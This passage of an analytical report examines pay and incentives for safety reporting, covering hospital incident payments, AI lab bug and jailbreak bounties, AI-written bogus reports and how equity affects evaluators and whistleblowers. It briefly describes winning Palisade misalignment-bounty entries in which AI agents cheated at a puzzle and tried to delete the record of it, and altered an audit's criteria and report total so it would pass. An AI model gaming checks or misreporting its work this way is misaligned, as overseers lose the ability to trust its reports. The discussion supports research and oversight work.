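These studies provide much more evidence about the number of reports than about their value. A resident who needs one more report to reach a target can submit something trivial, such as a missing box of gloves. *Implementation of a novel TRIZ-based model*, a study of a healthcare centre, found that teaching staff to recognise adverse events produced many non-essential reports, which burdened the people who had to process them. The centre wasn't paying staff for volume, so a payment per report could easily make the problem worse. In an AI lab, the same people would often have to review the trivial reports and investigate the serious ones.

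The surgeons' results are somewhat reassuring about the quality of reports. The share in which the person described their own incident rose from 60% to 94.5%, and a surgeon usually knows more about what went wrong in her own operation than a witness does. But paying people to report their own incidents may not increase reports about colleagues. *Hospital Climate and Peer Report Intention on Adverse Medical Events* concludes from a survey of health workers that cash rewards encourage them to report each other's errors, but the survey measured what people said they intended to do, which, as with blood donors, is poor evidence of what they would do.

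The hospital studies are least helpful on what happens when the payment ends. Vijayan and Limon found that reporting was still high six months after their project, but the prize was only a share of $10, so few residents can have been reporting for the money. The nearest large body of evidence comes from British family doctors, whom the government has paid since 2004 for meeting quality targets. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* pools studies of these payments. One year after the government introduced a payment, the typical measure of quality was 6.1 percentage points higher than expected from its earlier trend, but after three years the difference had almost disappeared. One year after the government withdrew a payment, the typical measure was 10.7 points lower than expected, and after three years it was 12.8 points lower.

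Reported quality fell more when payments were withdrawn than it rose when they were introduced, but this is weak evidence of crowding out. The two figures come from different sets of measures, 83 for introducing payments and 31 for withdrawing them, so the difference between them means little. The fall may also reflect less reporting, since a doctor who is no longer paid for recording a blood pressure check may still do the check without filling in the form.

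Hospital staff often describe reporting as a matter of conscience. In interviews at South African public hospitals, described in *Policy implementers' perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, a physiotherapist said that keeping an incident secret would make it impossible to sleep. Seeing no result wore people down. "I filled in hundreds of PSIs, but nothing has happened," said one doctor, referring to patient safety incident reports. Psychiatric nurses interviewed for *Perceptions and Enhancement Needs of Psychiatric Nurses on Patient Safety Competency* gave other reasons for staying silent about minor events, including extra paperwork, blame and mockery from colleagues. None of these people was protecting a bonus. A hospital that paid them for each report might get more reports for a while, but the payments would not fix the problems they reported, such as broken beds.

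### Bonuses for warnings that come true

There is much less evidence from companies that build AI. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed eight people whose work involved thinking about possible harms from AI systems. One said a former employer let staff write papers about potential hazards and paid them a bonus if the failure they had predicted later happened.

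Paying for a warning only if the predicted failure happens means nobody gets paid for reporting trivial or imaginary hazards. But it also means engineers get nothing for the most useful warnings, the ones that prevent accidents. Suppose an engineer thinks a flaw has a 20% chance of causing a failure, and the bonus is $10,000. Her expected bonus is $2,000 if the company ignores her warning, but zero if it fixes the flaw and prevents the failure.

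The interviewee didn't name a result, and one person's recollection of an unidentified employer doesn't establish that AI labs do this. Martelaro and colleagues had difficulty finding people who would talk. They approached 37 people to find eight participants, two of whom asked to see the questions beforehand. The interviews also indicated that the risk of culpability had discouraged organisations from looking for hazards, which is a reason a company might not want hazard papers, with or without a bonus. A document predicting an accident can help engineers prevent it, but victims' lawyers can use the same document if the accident happens.

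If an AI lab copied the hospitals, the results would depend heavily on whom it paid. Duke's roughly 900 trainees had filed fewer than one report for every ten people in the year before the programme, so there was hardly any unpaid reporting for the money to displace. Most engineers at an AI lab are probably similar, since they come across flaws while doing other work and have little habit of writing them up. Safety staff already look for flaws and report them as their main work, which makes them more like the Senegalese participants who gave generously before the bonus was introduced. Paying them per report would therefore be riskier and would benefit the lab less.

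## Bug bounties: programme data and surveys of the people who take part

Companies that run bug bounties mostly pay people outside the company, and they track what they get for the money. A company publishes a scope, which lists the products covered and the kinds of flaw it will pay for. Anyone eligible who finds such a flaw reports it with enough proof for the company's engineers to reproduce it. The engineers judge how serious the flaw is, which largely determines the payment. The finder usually has to keep the flaw secret until the company agrees to disclosure.

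Researchers who find a real flaw may still earn little or nothing. Under the May 2026 rules of its public security bounty, Anthropic requires a working demonstration of the flaw and pays only the first person to report it, so someone can spend a month on a flaw and earn nothing because another person reported it a day earlier. Several flaws with one underlying cause earn a single bounty, and a report that only leads Anthropic to describe a risk in its documentation may earn $100. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.

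### What AI labs pay for

That bounty covers Anthropic's code and infrastructure. It excludes harmful answers from the models, including those produced with jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). Anthropic asks people to report these by email and doesn't mention a reward. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have all started AI bug bounties in recent years.

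OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March (OpenAI, 2026), with a top reward of $7,500 (Briefly, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*). It also runs a private bounty for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across a set of dangerous questions, and it doubled that reward in July (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has a similar private programme. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it alongside rival programmes. Google's rewards depend on how important the product is, and bonuses can raise the top reward from $20,000 to $30,000 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*).

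| Programme | What earns a reward | Who can take part | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways around account controls | The public | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, biology | A universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's set of biosafety questions | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, jailbreaks | A new jailbreak that gets detailed answers to harmful biological questions | Accepted or invited researchers who sign a non-disclosure agreement | $35,000 |
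| Google, AI products | Harmful actions by AI products, leaks of users' data, theft of a model's parameters | The public | $30,000 |

The labs reserve their largest safety rewards for private programmes with a very hard task. OpenAI's public safety programme offers much less than its security bounty, whose maximum the company raised from $20,000 to $100,000 (*Security on the path to AGI*). A few days after the safety programme launched, DIGIT found that OpenAI had rewarded two safety reports, for an average of $500, compared with 417 security reports over the life of the older programme. By the time the forum essay appeared, the safety total was six, and the recent average had fallen to the $250 minimum. The essay's preferred explanation is that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust. The other possible explanations it gives are that few people know about the programme or that OpenAI is reluctant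 to pay.

Secrecy is a drawback of the private programmes. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* warns that some bounty hunters would have explored a model's weaknesses anyway and published what they found. If a lab pays them on condition of silence, the lab learns about the flaw but the public and other labs may not. This is a kind of crowding out, even if nobody's motives have changed.

### Flaws outside the rules

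The forum essay argues that all these programmes are too narrow. It proposes that labs pay for almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm, including dangerous information from a jailbreak and attempts by a model to blackmail its user. It also objects to OpenAI's rule that an attack hijacking a user's AI agent must work at least half the time to earn a reward. The objection is a good one, because somebody who tries an attack 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once even if it works only one time in ten.

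The best argument for narrow rules is that a bounty works well when engineers can confirm a flaw and then fix it. The essay quotes OpenAI's reason for excluding disallowed content, which is that such cases are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguishes a loophole, which needs a fix, from a feature that people can misuse, which may need protections against large-scale misuse. Flaws that appear only some of the time also take longer to check. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing a flaw once, a reviewer needs five attempts if it works half the time and 29 if it works a tenth of the time. If the report is false, the reviewer could make all 29 attempts and find nothing.

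A lab could require less reliability for the most dangerous flaws, but it would need a way to rank flaws by danger. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic invites researchers to submit such jailbreaks for its Fable 5 model, but published the scale without payment amounts.

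Even a bug bounty with a very broad scope would miss failures that outsiders can't see, such as the slow response to an alarm at OpenAI that David Robinson described.

### How reports respond to pay

Economists measure the response to pay with an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of reports when the reward rises by 1%. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) estimated an elasticity of only 0.1 to 0.2, using more than 3,800 monthly observations of programmes on HackerOne from August 2014 to January 2020. HackerOne runs bounties for other organisations and employed Ng.

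Suppose a company pays $800 for each of 100 valid reports a year, then doubles the reward. With an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, it would get between 107 and 115 reports. Its bill would rise from $80,000 to between $171,000 and $184,000, so each additional report would cost roughly $7,000 to $13,000. Most of the extra money would go to people who would have acted anyway, as with the Swedish vaccine payments.

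Sridhar and Ng's conclusion that hunters are "largely motivated by non-pecuniary factors" doesn't follow, because a hunter who badly wants money may already be finding every flaw she can, and doubling her reward won't make her more skilled. Skill seems scarce, since the top 7% of hackers submit nearly 40% of valid reports. The supply of flaws may also be limited. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) examined 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that, with each discovery, the chance of finding another flaw fell faster than the reward rose. Hunters who cared only about money would then move to a newer programme.

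Sridhar and Ng also couldn't measure how severe the reported flaws were or how much software each programme covered. A company may offer higher rewards because its remaining flaws are hard to find, so high rewards can coincide with few reports even if raising them increases reporting.

Google's data show that the response to higher rewards can vary widely between types of report. In July 2024 Google raised the top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, compared the following six months with the previous eighteen. The number of distinct flaws per month rose by about 37%, and the overall elasticity was about 0.2, close to Sridhar and Ng's estimate. But reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month while the average payment for them rose from about $5,100 to $13,000, an elasticity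 of 1.34. The estimated elasticity for flaws in the most sensitive systems was 7.24.

These categories contain few flaws, and the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 5.39 for exceptional reports and from 2.2 to 32.4 for the most sensitive systems. The number of high or critical severity flaws rose by only 55% although the average payment for them more than tripled, an elasticity of 0.24. There was no significant increase in two Google programmes that kept their rewards unchanged, which makes a general surge in bug hunting a less likely explanation.

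The higher rewards didn't attract more newcomers than usual, but they seem to have attracted a small group of very productive ones. Existing participants also turned to more valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that most hunters come across flaws incidentally and need only enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, while a professional minority chooses where to work partly by pay. Some of the new experts may have left other companies' programmes, much as blood donors left drives without gift cards, so overall security may have improved less than Google's did.

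### What hunters want

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, asked hunters directly about their motives. They collected possible motives in an initial survey, then had 159 hunters rate how much each one mattered. They gave each motive a weight, chosen so that the probability of a hunter preferring one motive to another is the first motive's weight divided by the sum of both weights.

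Bug hunters gave the most weight to money (0.191), followed by learning (0.170) and enjoyment (0.140), and gave altruism only 0.062. These weights imply that a typical hunter would prefer money to learning only about 53% of the time, but money to altruism about 75% of the time. When choosing between programmes, hunters cared most about scope, because broader rules gave them more places to look. One of the 24 people interviewed sometimes sought out programmes that paid nothing, because flaws were easier to find there.

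This survey seems to weaken Sridhar and Ng's conclusion, because the same kind of people who respond little to higher rewards also rank money first. But it covers only hunters who have already chosen to work for bounties, so it misses anyone put off by payment. Like the blood-donation surveys, it also relies entirely on self-reports.

Hunters complained most about slow replies or none, and next about unsatisfactory responses, such as a lower reward than expected. The South African doctor who had filed hundreds of incident reports without result had much the same complaint. A lab that wants hunters to keep reporting may find it cheaper to answer them promptly than to raise the reward.

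People will also do a lot of work for a small chance of a prize. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break a prototype safeguard, for a prize of up to $15,000 for a successful jailbreak. One full prize divided by the group's total hours would have been about $5 an hour. They may have enjoyed the challenge or wanted the experience, but some may have overestimated their chances. The organiser can't tell which explanation is right without changing or removing the prize.

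### Paying for examples of misbehaviour

In August and September 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, ran a bounty for examples of AI agents pursuing goals their users hadn't intended. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programme received 295 submissions and rewarded nine, or 3%. It paid one award of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250, for a total of $3,750, or about $13 per submission.

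In one winning entry, an AI agent had to solve a puzzle by hand. It wrote a program to generate the moves instead, and when the puzzle software detected the cheating, the agent tried to delete the file that recorded it. In another winning entry, an agent asked to audit transactions loosened the definition of a suspicious transaction and edited the total in the report so that the audit would pass. The forum essay argues that labs should reward finding failures like these. Palisade spent less on finding them than OpenAI's public safety programme pays for one top award, though reviewing the submissions also took staff time.

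The 3% understates how many submissions were useful. Palisade wanted cases that would make the public aware of AI risks, so its criteria included novelty and "viral potential", and an accurate example of familiar misbehaviour could lose. It published the submissions for other researchers to study. The prizes also gave people a reason to adjust a scenario until the agent misbehaved, which Turtayev and colleagues distinguish from finding unprompted misbehaviour in ordinary use. The collection can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens.

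### Reports written by AI

Palisade used an AI agent and a language model to screen its submissions before people judged them. Other organisations have received far more reports because AI lets people write plausible ones with almost no effort. If a report has a 1% chance of earning $500, its expected value is $5. That wouldn't justify a day of writing, but it is enough if a chatbot can produce the report in a minute. If each report takes half an hour to check, the company spends 50 hours of staff time for every valid one.

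The volunteers behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had run a bug bounty since April 2019 and ended it on 31 January 2026 to reduce what *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) calls "terror reporting". According to LWN, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, first tried a form asking people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

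In March 2026, Google warned about a surge of AI-generated reports, some describing bugs that didn't exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty, which paid between $100 and $31,337. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and expects to give an update on a redesigned programme in early 2027. The open-source bounty still accepts reports of supply-chain flaws, and a separate bounty covers flaws closely linked to Google's AI products (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google encouraged hunters to try its other programmes in the meantime, which could move the invalid reports there.

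Bug bounties are better evidence than the American blood drives for Titmuss's fear that payment lowers quality. The payments alone can't explain the flood of bad reports, since curl had paid bounties for years. They became a problem when AI tools made bad reports easier to produce and the reward for a lucky one stayed the same. AI tools also find real flaws, including some that people had missed for years, so banning them would lose valuable reports. Anthropic's rule is more sensible. The company may close AI-written reports that are false or merely theoretical, and it requires everyone to validate and demonstrate any flaw they report.

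Curl's decision could also help settle the argument about motives. If experienced hunters kept sending good reports without pay, that would be much better evidence of intrinsic or moral motivation than a low elasticity. A researcher would have to allow for improvements in AI tools over the same period and for the reduction in bad reports, which leaves maintainers more time for good ones.

### The people inside

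Google's engineers review every bug report, and most reports reveal no product flaw. If reviewers spend their days rejecting false alarms from outsiders, they may become slower to believe warnings from colleagues too. But an outside report can help an employee whose managers ignored her when she raised the same problem. The programme data are counts of reports and payments, so they can't show which effect is more common.

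Neither Anthropic's security rules nor OpenAI's announcement of its safety bounty covers whether employees may claim rewards. The unnamed employer that paid staff for predicting failures that later happened had something close to an internal bounty. A lab that opened its bounty to employees might get more reports from its engineers, but it would also be paying the people who build the system to find its flaws.

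The crudest risk is that an engineer plants a flaw and then reports it. Barring employees from claiming bounties doesn't remove this risk, because she could have a friend outside the company report the flaw and split the money with her. She would be foolish to risk her job for $250, but $50,000 or $100,000 would be more tempting.

OpenAI has announced limited-time promotions that pay bonuses for certain kinds of security report. An outside hunter who expects a promotion has a reason to delay reporting a flaw, and an employee might know the date in advance. If she finds a flaw in January and holds it until a promotion in March, users stay exposed for two months, and it would be hard to prove that she didn't find it in March.

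A rule that pays only the first reporter could also make colleagues secretive. An engineer who half understands a flaw would normally ask a colleague about it, but under an internal bounty that colleague might finish the work and file the report. Outside hunters also compete for rewards, yet 22 of the 24 people Akgul and colleagues interviewed said that hunters frequently exchange information, and some had found collaborators that way. But much of what hunters share is general technique or flaws that companies have already disclosed, whereas safety staff need to discuss flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

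Restricting the bounty to outsiders avoids these problems but may cause resentment. A safety researcher who finds a universal jailbreak at work gets her usual salary, while an outsider who finds one could get $50,000, so she may feel that the lab values the outsider's work more. The difference in pay is less unfair than it looks, because she is also paid in the months when she finds nothing and the outsider isn't.

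## Equity: studies of stock pay and cases from AI labs

Many AI lab employees hold shares in their employer worth far more than any bounty or safety bonus. Those shares give the people who might have to delay a product a personal interest in the company's valuation. That interest could outweigh their sense of duty even if their sense of duty is as strong as ever.

### Vesting and cashing out

A start-up typically grants a new employee shares, or options to buy shares at a fixed price, that vest over four years. Nothing vests in the first year, and then a quarter of the grant vests at once. OpenAI abolished this one-year wait in December 2025. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, suggests that the company would rather risk somebody leaving after six months with a considerable sum than miss out on a good researcher. The change may also matter for safety,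 because a new evaluator who sees something alarming in her third month no longer has to stay another nine months to earn her first shares.

Vested shares in a private company are still hard to sell because there is no public market for them. Some companies therefore arrange tender offers, in which current and former employees can sell vested shares to outside investors at a set price. According to *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Smalera, 2026), more than 600 people sold about $6.6 billion of shares in OpenAI's October 2025 tender offer. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, which would total about $2.25 billion and leave an average of about $8 million for each of the others. The company can decide who may take part and how much each person may sell, so even former employees may want to stay on good terms with it.

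An employee's incentives depend on how much of her equity has vested and how much she has sold.

| What she holds | If she resigns | If the company's value falls |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares | She loses them | She loses money only if she stays until they vest |
| Vested shares she can't yet sell | She usually keeps them, but may need the company's permission to sell | She loses money |
| Cash from shares she has sold | She keeps it | She loses nothing |

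The same grant can therefore discourage someone from leaving in her first year and make it easy for her to resign in her fifth.

### The sums involved

OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, when it had roughly 4,000 employees (Fore 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). Adjusted for inflation, that is about six times what Google was paying when it went public.

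Anthropic's employees now hold shares that they can sell on a stock exchange. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 for a listing on 19 November. According to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other awards. At $83 a share, the options are worth about $80 each, or roughly $144 billion in total, and the other awards are worth roughly $91 billion.

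Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, gives a similar total of $232 billion, an average of about $44 million across 5,300 employees. Early employees with very large holdings raise that average. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million, which would put the typical holding near $10 million.

Anthropic staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) lists further dates, from 27 to 76 days after the prospectus, on which other restricted shares may become eligible for sale. Employees who want to be less exposed to the share price will soon be able to sell some of their shares, though they may not want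 to. Smalera reports that Anthropic's tender offer in April 2026, at a valuation of $350 billion, attracted fewer sellers than buyers had hoped because employees preferred to keep their shares. The listing price valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

### The price of a delay

Suppose a safety evaluator holds $4 million in her lab's shares. She finds a problem that will take two months to fix, and she expects the delay to cut the company's valuation by 5%. Her shares would lose $200,000 in value, ten times as much as a $20,000 bonus for catching the problem. If she held $44 million in shares, she would lose $2.2 million. A 5% fall in Anthropic's valuation would cost its employees about $11.6 billion in total. As with the bonus for a team of 20, she may worry more about her colleagues' money than about her own.

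She would expect to lose the full $200,000 only if she were certain that her report would cause the delay. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance that managers will listen, her expected loss is $20,000, which equals the bonus. She also loses nothing if the value recovers within months and she wasn't planning to sell until later.

Staying silent could also cost her money. Suppose the problem, left unfixed, has a 10% chance of causing an accident that halves the valuation. The expected loss from saying nothing is then also 5%, so her shares give her no reason to keep quiet. Equity can give employees a strong reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company, but it gives them no reason to prevent harm to outsiders that doesn't affect the share price, such as a fraud that nobody ever traces back to the model.

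When a share price falls, recent recruits can lose a much larger proportion of their options' value than early staff, although early staff have more dollars at stake. If a share trades at $83, a 5% fall takes about 5% off the value of an option to buy at $2.91. If a later recruit has options to buy at $83 and the share price has risen to $90, she would make $7 on each option by exercising it immediately. A 5% fall would take the share price to $85.50 and her gain to $2.50, a loss of 64%.

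All of this can happen without crowding out. A lab that mistook the evaluator's silence for a loss of motivation might try to inspire her, but she is silent because of the $200,000 at stake.

### Stock options and silence about fraud

Nobody seems to have compared safety reporting by AI lab employees who hold different amounts of equity. The closest evidence comes from companies sued by investors over their accounts. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, examined stock options for non-executive employees. A company that overstates its profits usually has an inflated share price, which falls when the truth comes out, so employees with options have a reason to hope the misreporting stays hidden.

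The sample covered 784 shareholder actions against 663 companies. From the start of the misreporting until its discovery, these companies granted ordinary employees options worth an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at similar companies that investors had not accused. They also granted more during this period than in other years. Fortune (2017) reports a 14% increase during periods of alleged misreporting. That is much smaller than the gap between the two averages, presumably because it comes from a different comparison. Among the misreporting companies, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid a whistleblower's allegation.

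Call and colleagues conclude that the options discouraged employees from speaking up, which is what managers with something to hide would want. Richard Sloan (2016) disagreed in a reply in the same journal, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, calling the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects".

Other explanations could fit the pattern. A company short of cash may pay people in options and also be tempted to exaggerate its profits. An overvalued company may use options because recruits think they are worth a lot. Or employees with options may have helped to inflate the share price, rather than keeping quiet while executives did it. The sample also leaves out undiscovered fraud, so if options are very good at keeping employees quiet, the companies where they worked best would be missing.

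Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, tested two of these explanations on a related question. They found that companies manipulated their reported earnings more when ordinary employees received more options, and that neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained this. The companies did this by changing the business itself, such as by postponing useful spending to meet a profit target, rather than by changing accounting estimates. *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), the researchers' own summary, suggests that monitors look harder at a company's financial reporting when ordinary employees have large equity grants. The link between options and manipulation was weaker where monitoring was more intense.

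The closest equivalent at an AI lab would be postponing a safety test to meet a launch date, which breaks no accounting rule and would require many people to go along with it. But Holderness and colleagues studied earnings rather than whistleblowing, so their tests only partly address the objections to the earlier study.

Experiments can avoid some of these problems because researchers can give similar people different kinds of pay. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* describes two opposing predictions. Executives with stock should be more willing to report fraud because shareholders benefit in the long run when it is stopped early, but less willing if they can sell before it comes out. The paper cites a 2018 experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman in which stock that managers were free to sell made them less willing to blow the whistle. That result supports making safety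 staff hold their shares for years, but such experiments ask people what they would do in an imaginary case, and the blood-donation research found such answers unreliable.

### A stake in the answer

A worker who knows that a delay will cost her $200,000 can try to ignore the money, but experiments on conflicts of interest suggest that it may still change her opinion of whether the delay is necessary.

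In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, participants read the documents from a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Each then negotiated on behalf of one side. They also predicted what the judge had awarded, and earned extra money if their predictions were close. Among people who knew their side before reading the documents, those representing the motorcyclist predicted about $19,000 more than those representing the driver. When people learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $7,000.

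The participants had good reason to be accurate, so the gap between the two sides' estimates probably wasn't just a bargaining tactic. People who knew which side they were on seem to have given more weight to the evidence that favoured it as they read. If evaluators do the same, a lab could reduce the bias by having them write down, before they see any results, which ones would justify a delay. This wouldn't remove the bias, because evaluators usually own their shares long before they design the test.

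Auditors are a closer comparison. In an experiment that Max Bazerman, Loewenstein and Don Moore described in 2002, people valued a fictional company, some as the seller's auditor and others as the buyer's. The researchers gave everyone the same information and paid them for accurate private estimates. The sellers' auditors still gave values about 30% higher on average than the buyers' auditors. Participants held no shares in the company and had known their "client" for less than an afternoon.

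Disclosure of financial interests, which some readers wanted from people who leave AI companies on grounds of conscience, can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. Advisers suggested about $16.50 on average when they earned more for accurate guesses, and about $20 when they earned more if the other person guessed too high. When they also had to disclose that incentive, they suggested about $24. They may have felt entitled to exaggerate after warning people, or expected people to discount the advice. Disclosure helped in later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, where advisers who could choose to avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they had to disclose it.

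All these experiments used small sums and brief, artificial tasks. They show that a financial stake can bias an honest estimate, but they don't show how much $4 million in shares would bias an experienced evaluator. She has a reputation to protect and colleagues who will check her work, although those colleagues also own shares.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and the exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on forecasting and governance. He resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. In its exit paperwork, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise confidential. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity.

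Kokotajlo refused to sign. His equity was worth about $1.7 million, which he said was around 85% of his family's net worth. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported the agreements in May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI similar powers, including some that Altman had signed.

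Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit paperwork and released most former employees from the promises they had already made. Kokotajlo therefore didn't have to give up his shares. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI would also let former employees sell in tender offers on the same terms as current ones. This mattered because a company that can't cancel former employees' shares can still make them nearly worthless for years by blocking their sale.

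Kokotajlo's choice is strong evidence that a large sum doesn't always override a moral motive. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary equity, because OpenAI's agreement threatened him with losing all his shares if he spoke, while anything he said about the company would have lowered their value only slightly, if at all. Lawmakers have since tried to remove such threats more generally with bills on equity clawback, but shareholders would still have the smaller incentive to avoid lowering the value of their own shares.

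### Jacob Coxon and the shares he kept

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning on social media that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. He told Axios, in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had been there only four months. Anthropic's shares start to vest after six months, so he left with none. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) puts his time at the lab at three years, which would have been long enough to earn a lot of equity.

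"I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. That is true, and he gave up a great deal to be able to say it, since Anthropic went public ten weeks later. However, he still held equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before. This seems a weak reason to doubt his motives. Bad publicity for Anthropic might help OpenAI, its main rival, but his warning concerned the whole industry, and stricter regulation or a loss of confidence in AI would probably hurt OpenAI's value as well.

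Coxon also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that it would, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His resignation is therefore evidence of what he feared and what he was willing to give up to say so, not of wrongdoing at the lab.

### The people who stayed

Some of Coxon's former colleagues agreed with him in public and kept their jobs. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger presumably had shares, and the company was about to go public, so holding equity evidently doesn't keep every employee from speaking out.

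This kind of speech may cost shareholders very little. Coxon's posts reached an audience of more than 100 million, and Anthropic's listing still broke the record for money raised. A general warning that AI could kill everyone apparently didn't put investors off, but a specific warning that the next model isn't ready could delay revenue. The public rarely hears whether anyone has given a warning of that kind.

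Researchers with scarce skills also have a lot of bargaining power. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that employees say they helped push OpenAI towards working with state lawmakers on regulation. It also reports that OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. High pay partly reflects that scarcity, so well-paid people may speak freely because their employer can't easily replace them.

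Outsiders can't tell from resignations how many other employees keep quiet for money. Suppose two labs each have 100 safety staff, 40 of whom have serious doubts about their employer. At one lab, 35 of the doubters stay because they think they can do more good inside, while at the other, 35 stay because of their shares. The other five at each lab resign and explain why, so the two labs look the same from outside. The 35 who stay might not know their own motives either, since the experiments on judgement suggest that a person with a stake can sincerely come to believe that staying is right.

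### Meta's offers

In 2025 Meta tried to hire leading researchers from its rivals, and the competition pushed the industry's largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman said in June that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Several well-known OpenAI researchers joined Meta within weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that many of his employees had refused Meta's offers, and that Anthropic wouldn't match them because it would be unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague.

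Two people who at first turned down offers from Meta later changed their minds. According to The New York Times, the young researcher Matt Deitke turned down about $125 million over four years, then accepted when Meta doubled the offer. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed that description. Tulloch joined Meta that October.

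The refusals at Anthropic are weak evidence that its staff cared about the mission more than money, though some of them probably did. They already held shares in a company that investors had valued at $61.5 billion that spring and that was worth $1.5 trillion at its listing. An employee who expected even part of that rise could have refused Meta purely for financial reasons. Stronger evidence would be an employee with no equity refusing a much higher salary elsewhere.

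### Paying evaluators in cash

One proposal is to pay cash rather than equity to the people who judge whether a model is dangerous, so that they have no financial stake in the answer. Auditing in the United States already has a similar rule, which bars accountants from owning shares in a company whose accounts they audit.

Companies often pay in equity because they lack cash, but this is a weak reason for a large lab to do so. Replacing $1.5 million of stock a year with cash for each of 50 evaluators would cost Anthropic $75 million a year. The company has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

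Recruitment is a more serious problem. Someone who took cash instead of Anthropic shares in April 2026 would have missed a roughly fourfold rise in the company's valuation by November. The best evaluators can usually also work on making models more capable, so a lab that offered equity only for that work would be paying them to leave safety. The lab could offer evaluators more cash to compensate, but nobody knows in advance how much would be enough. It would also have to define who counts as an evaluator, and people would find it harder to move between teams if their form of pay changed when they moved.

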